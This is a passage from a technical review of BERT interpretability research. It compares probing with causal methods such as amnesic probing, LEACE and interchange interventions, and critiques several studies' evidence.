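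They also found that the gate reduced the average size of the attention output from 0.71 to 0.05. The reduced output was close in size to the ungated model's, which suggests that the gate had replaced the sink as the way to keep unneeded updates small. Laitenberger and colleagues speculated that pretraining with GateSkip might likewise stop a model from relying on the start token. Qiu and colleagues' results make this plausible but don't settle it, because GateSkip's gate acts only after the model has merged the heads, so it can't silence individual heads.

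Comparing models pretrained with and without gates gives different evidence from a gate map. The sink shrinks when gates give heads another way to do nothing, which supports Bondarenko and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary models develop it. Qiu and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use the most effective version of the gate. These gates are part of the original network, so their values describe the model people use. A low value still shows only that the model scaled down a head's output, and an ablation would be needed to show whether the remaining output affects the answer.

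## Tests of whether BERT uses what a probe finds

Probes show what BERT's hidden states encode. To find out what the model's output depends on, researchers have removed a property from the hidden states or swapped hidden states between two inputs. The removal experiments suggest that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words but hardly uses phrase boundaries at its last layer, although probes find both there. The size of the effects depends heavily on the method of removal.

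### A property that nothing reads

Suppose BERT used two of the 768 numbers in each hidden state to mark nouns, with (1, −1) for a noun and (−1, 1) for any other word. Suppose also that no attention head, feed-forward block or output layer used or changed these two numbers, so the residual connections carried them through all 12 layers. Layer normalisation would rescale them, but swapping the two numbers doesn't change the vector's mean or variance, so the other 766 numbers would be the same whether or not the word was a noun.

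A probe could then identify nouns with 100% accuracy at every layer, and a scalar mix could put a large weight on any layer, yet reversing every mark would not change any of BERT's predictions. Control tasks with random labels would not reveal this problem, because the probe does read the property from the hidden states.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example. A network receives three numbers and has three hidden units, which hold the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. The output copies the second unit. For the input 1, 2, 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read 1 + 2 from the first unit without error, but the output would still be 6 if that unit were set to 100.

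### Removing a property by projection

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT-base's last hidden states and measured how well the model could still predict words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on from every hidden state.
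3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it scores within one point of always guessing the commonest label.

For a single direction w, the removal is

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) · w

For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then w·h is 4 and w·w is 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − (4/2) × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The dot product of h′ with w is 0. The same is true of every vector after the removal, so the classifier can no longer separate them. The removal acts as a hard gate on a direction instead of on a head or a token. It has to be repeated because a new classifier can often find the same property along other directions.

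Any change to the hidden states might harm word prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In their first experiment, BERT sees the word it has to predict, and its accuracy before any removal is about 94%. All figures below are percentages, except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
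|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information harmed word prediction far more than removing random directions did. Phrase boundaries resemble the unread noun marks, since a probe finds them easily but removing them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the last layer.

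The result for dependencies is hard to interpret because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the vector, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. In another control, Elazar and colleagues attached the correct labels to the damaged vectors and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the 45 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so the projection had removed other information too.

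Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing the property (p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score does not imply use. The conclusion is right, but the correlation is weak support for it, because with six properties even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. The correlation also uses the total damage, without subtracting the damage from removing random directions. Subtracting it from the published figures gives a rank correlation of about 0.58, which is still compatible with chance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one property that is easy to read but has no effect when removed is enough to show that a high probe score does not imply use.

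### Which words and layers the removal affects

Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each target word masked, as in pretraining, which lowers BERT's accuracy to 57% before anything is removed. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy to 33%, while removing random directions reduced it to 55%. Accuracy fell most for function words, from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns.

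The errors also fit the missing property. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after. A general loss of information would be less likely to produce this specific confusion.

Removing a property can do the most harm at a different layer from the one where a probe predicts it best. With the target word visible, probes predicted parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing them did the most harm at layer 11, where the drop was 41 points larger than with random removal. With the word masked, probes were accurate only towards the last layers, while removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. Neither pattern fits a pipeline in which parts of speech matter mainly in the lowest layers, though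 the original pipeline study used BERT-large.

A small effect at a low layer can also mean that later layers rebuilt the property. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. When they removed it from a higher layer, the probes lost 17 to 46 points. BERT may therefore use part-of-speech information at layer 3 and still predict words well without it there, because later layers can recover it from the remaining information.

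### How much of the damage comes from the method

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these experiments with INLP and with two methods that are more precise, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection takes the average hidden state for each label, subtracts the average for all other labels, and removes the resulting direction. It removes one direction per label, 12 to 45 in these experiments, while INLP removed 240 to 779 with the target word visible.

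The other method comes from *LEACE* (2023), which proves that no linear classifier can predict a property with a lower average loss than a constant guess if, and only if, the hidden states have the same average for every label. This holds for any convex loss, such as the usual cross-entropy. With such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss on the nouns can't be lower than its loss on the nouns' average hidden state. The same is true for verbs, so if nouns and verbs have the same average hidden state, using the input can't make the classifier better than a constant guess.

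LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the hidden states, measured by mean squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − average h)

W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values, such as whether a word starts a phrase, LEACE removes at most one direction, while INLP removed 36.

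The table shows word accuracy with the target word visible, starting from 94.1%.

| Removed from the hidden states | Dependencies | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, by INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Equal number of random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Property, by mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Equal number of random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Property, by LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
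| Equal number of random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of three cases, whereas removing the property always did more harm with the newer methods. All three methods reduced a linear probe to about chance accuracy, yet removing dependencies lowered the score by 85 points with INLP and only 7 with LEACE. Most of the drop with INLP therefore probably came from losing other information, although INLP may also have destroyed nonlinear information about dependencies that LEACE leaves in place.

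INLP's failure against the random control looks worse than it was, because the control removed more dimensions than INLP did. In the version with masked words, removing 738 INLP directions for dependencies reduced the number of independent dimensions in the data by only 425, evidently because many of the directions overlap. Random directions hardly ever overlap completely, so removing 738 of them leaves about 30 of 768 dimensions. The cosine similarity between the original and randomly reduced vectors was 0.19, close to the √(30/768) ≈ 0.20 expected when 30 dimensions remain. A fairer control would remove 425 random directions.

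### Traces that a linear method leaves behind

Information can remain even when the averages are equal. Suppose one number in the hidden state is always 0 for verbs, and is 1 for half of the nouns and −1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but squaring the number separates nouns from verbs perfectly. BERT's feed-forward blocks are nonlinear and could use this remaining information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can remain informative after LEACE when judged by how well it ranks pairs of examples, because LEACE's guarantee covers only the average loss.

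*LEACE* introduces a partial remedy, concept scrubbing, which applies the removal at every layer in turn. If a layer rebuilds a property in linear form, the next removal takes it out again, but nonlinear traces can survive between removals.

Several newer methods try to remove those traces, mostly to keep models from using attributes such as gender. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) keeps only some dimensions of each vector and tries to make the groups indistinguishable within them. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the attribute harder to recover. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) finds that a suitable classifier can still partly recover attributes that earlier nonlinear methods tried to remove. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents a method that guarantees complete removal under stated conditions and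 tests it on BERT vectors used to predict people's professions.

Elazar and colleagues designed amnesic probing so that researchers could replace INLP with such methods. But stronger removal makes damage to other information harder to control. If a method has to discard most dimensions to hide parts of speech, a drop in word prediction could again come from losing either the parts of speech or other information.

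Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure on BERT. Their sentences resemble "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should be "locks" because "boy" is singular. An intervention on the grammatical number of "boy" is complete if it fully changes it, and selective if it leaves the number of "keys" unchanged. Separately trained probes measure both, and reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores. For example, an intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of only 0.45.

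No method was reliable at every layer. Methods that change a property to another value, such as singular to plural, were more reliable at all layers than methods that remove the property. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. The scoring may put removal at a disadvantage, because it counts removal as complete only if the checking probe gives singular and plural equal probability. A probe trained on intact vectors may not do that when it receives a vector with no information about grammatical number.

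### Swapping hidden states between inputs

Geiger and colleagues avoid artificial vectors by replacing a hidden state with one that the same model computed for another input. They call this an interchange intervention. It tests whether the model follows a proposed algorithm, in three steps:

1. Write down an algorithm with named intermediate values.
2. Choose a location in the network that might hold one of those values.
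3. Swap the hidden states at that location between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that one unit holds the sum of the first two. For the input 1, 2, 3, the researcher replaces that unit's value with its value for the input 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the earlier network with the unread unit, the output would stay at 6, and the hypothesis would fail even though a probe supports it.

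The method was applied to a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MQNLI, a dataset of artificial sentence pairs full of quantifiers and negations. The model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The algorithm compares matching words, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences.

In the pair "some baker eats some stale bread" and "some baker eats some bread", the first sentence entails the second because "stale bread" is narrower than "bread". In another pair, the objects are "book" and "old book", so the relation is reversed. If a hidden state holds the relation between the objects, moving that state from the second pair into the first should change BERT's answer from "entailment" to "neutral". The two pairs can be about different things, because only the relation should transfer.

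For each location, they ran about a million swaps among 1,000 examples that the model had labelled correctly, then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted output. For the relation between the objects, the best location was layer 4, above the adjective in the first sentence's object. BERT matched the algorithm on a substantial share of the examples for almost all intermediate values, while a recurrent network matched it on far fewer. The recurrent network also reached only 46% accuracy on the task, compared with BERT's 88%.

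The size of these groups can be misleading. A location that BERT doesn't use passes every swap for which the algorithm predicts no change, and a group needed to contain only one swap that should change the answer. Geiger and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the success rate on swaps that should change the answer.

BERT's training included the correct relations between matching phrases as well as whole sentences, and without those extra examples its accuracy was only 55%. The experiment therefore shows that BERT can learn and use these intermediate steps when training supplies them, but it gives little reason to expect them in a BERT trained only on whole sentences.

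### Probes and gradients on the same model

On this model, probes could predict the relation between the objects from nearly every location that Geiger and colleagues examined, and subtracting the accuracy on random labels did not change this result. Swaps had the predicted effect at only a few locations, so BERT apparently makes little use of the relation in most of the locations where a probe finds it.

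Integrated gradients agreed better with the swaps. When two sentences differed in only one position, the method gave higher scores to the hidden states above that position than to those above a randomly chosen matching position. This makes sense because integrated gradients measure how the output responds to changes, while a probe doesn't use the output.

But an importance score doesn't show what a hidden state contains. If a network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 by computing 3 + 4 in one unit and 5 + 2 in another, integrated gradients give both units a score of 7. Swapping in a value from another input can distinguish them. Replacing the first unit's value with its value on an input that begins with 1 and 1 changes the output from 14 to 9, as expected if that unit holds the sum of the first two numbers.

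Later methods swap only some directions within a hidden state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that such a swap can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for singular and −1 for plural, but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but would affect the output if it changed. Swapping the whole vector (1, 0) for (−1, 0) correctly leaves the output unchanged. Swapping only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) produces (0, −1), which changes the output because the second coordinate is no longer 0. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to represent grammatical number.

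In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept, and that the reported cases result from how the critics trained and evaluated the method. The illusion objection does not apply to the BERT experiment, because that experiment swapped whole hidden states.

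### One direction, several apparent meanings

Many studies interpret part of a network by listing the words or sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show that this method can be unreliable. They passed 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT-base and, for each neuron in the final CLS vector, listed the ten sentences with the highest values.

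Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each dataset. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one dataset would probably have accepted the first explanation they found.

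Annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random or the ones that most strongly activated a neuron or a random direction. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences. Since patterns were about as common for random directions as for neurons, finding one is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. A neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

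Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the extreme sentences along any direction come from a different region in each. Sentences with similar content also lie close together, so the top ten often share a topic unrelated to the direction. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator averaged 0.56 patterns per list and another averaged 1.6.

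Some directions keep a meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of neuron–word pairs. By chance, it would happen for 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset and almost never in all four.

Lists of words that a gate keeps need the same caution. If a gate trained on film reviews stays open for "superb" and "dull", it may respond to sentiment, to adjectives, or to something that happens to coincide with them in reviews. Running the unchanged gate on news articles or novels would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could also mix its word lists with lists from random gates and ask annotators to describe both without knowing which is which.

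DiffMask is partly protected because it checks whether the kept words preserve the model's output. This supports the claim that those words are sufficient in a given text, but not a general description such as "the model looks for adjectives", which still depends on someone reading a list from one dataset.

### Studies that measure something other than the model's output

An experiment can use gradients or even change hidden states without testing what the model uses. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) calculates which hidden states most affect a probe's answer. In the upper layers, SEP and full stops mattered most for predicting sentence length. The word piece "s" was important for both tense and number, and in higher layers BERT's vectors for it form two clusters, one for verbs such as "reads" and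 one for plurals such as "books". These findings explain where the probe's information comes from, but they don't involve BERT's own predictions.

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, does intervene, using activation patching. Like interchange interventions, this method replaces hidden states from one sentence with those from a contrasting sentence, but it doesn't derive a predicted output from an algorithm. Swapping positive words for negative ones had the largest effects in layers 0 to 3 of GPT-2's 12 layers, and these effects varied little with context. For changes in context, such as negation and sarcasm, layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%, although Hatua had expected the middle layers to contribute most.

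However, the experiment measures effects on the output of a linear probe on GPT-2's last layer, not on the words GPT-2 predicts. It shows which layers influence the sentiment encoded in the last layer, but not whether GPT-2 uses that sentiment to continue a text. One could test this by patching a review and comparing the probabilities of "recommend" and "avoid" as the next word. The choice of probe may also favour late layers, because a patch at layer 11 changes the vectors just before they reach the probe, so almost no later computation can weaken its effect.

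The claim that one late mechanism handles nearly all kinds of context is also doubtful because the paper's results are inconsistent. The paper reports that layers 9 to 11 are the three strongest for 13 of 15 kinds, but also that seven kinds have their strongest layer among layers 0 to 2. These can't both be true of the same measurements. The paper also gives the number of kinds as 14 in one place and 15 in another.

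In *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026) measure the length of each token's hidden state at layer 8 of BERT-base, without intervening on the model. They treat tokens with longer vectors as more important. In "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", the longest vectors belong to "prime" (21.98), "minister" (21.41) and "Canada" (21.40). They conclude that layer 8 emphasizes meaningful words.

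The numbers hardly support this, since "of" has a length of 21.38 in the same sentence. In "Who is the president of France?", the question mark ranks second. A second table for the question about Canada gives different lengths for the same layer. There, "of" ranks above both "prime" and "minister", and the question mark has a length of 19.85 instead of 10.91.

Layer normalisation also makes a hidden state's length a poor measure of its importance in BERT. It gives every hidden state almost exactly the same length, √768 or about 27.7, before applying a learned scale and shift. The remaining differences in length depend on how each vector's values combine with the scale and shift, which are the same for all tokens.

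Ghosh and colleagues also compare "Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!" with "Enjoying a beautiful walk at the beach!". The vectors of the changed words move most, by 17.8 and 15.8, while those of unchanged words such as "at" move by up to 8.9. This shows that context affects the hidden states at layer 8, but the study doesn't measure any prediction. To test whether long vectors matter, one could fine-tune BERT on a task, replace the longest quarter of the hidden states at layer 8 with a baseline vector, and check whether this changes more answers than replacing a random quarter.
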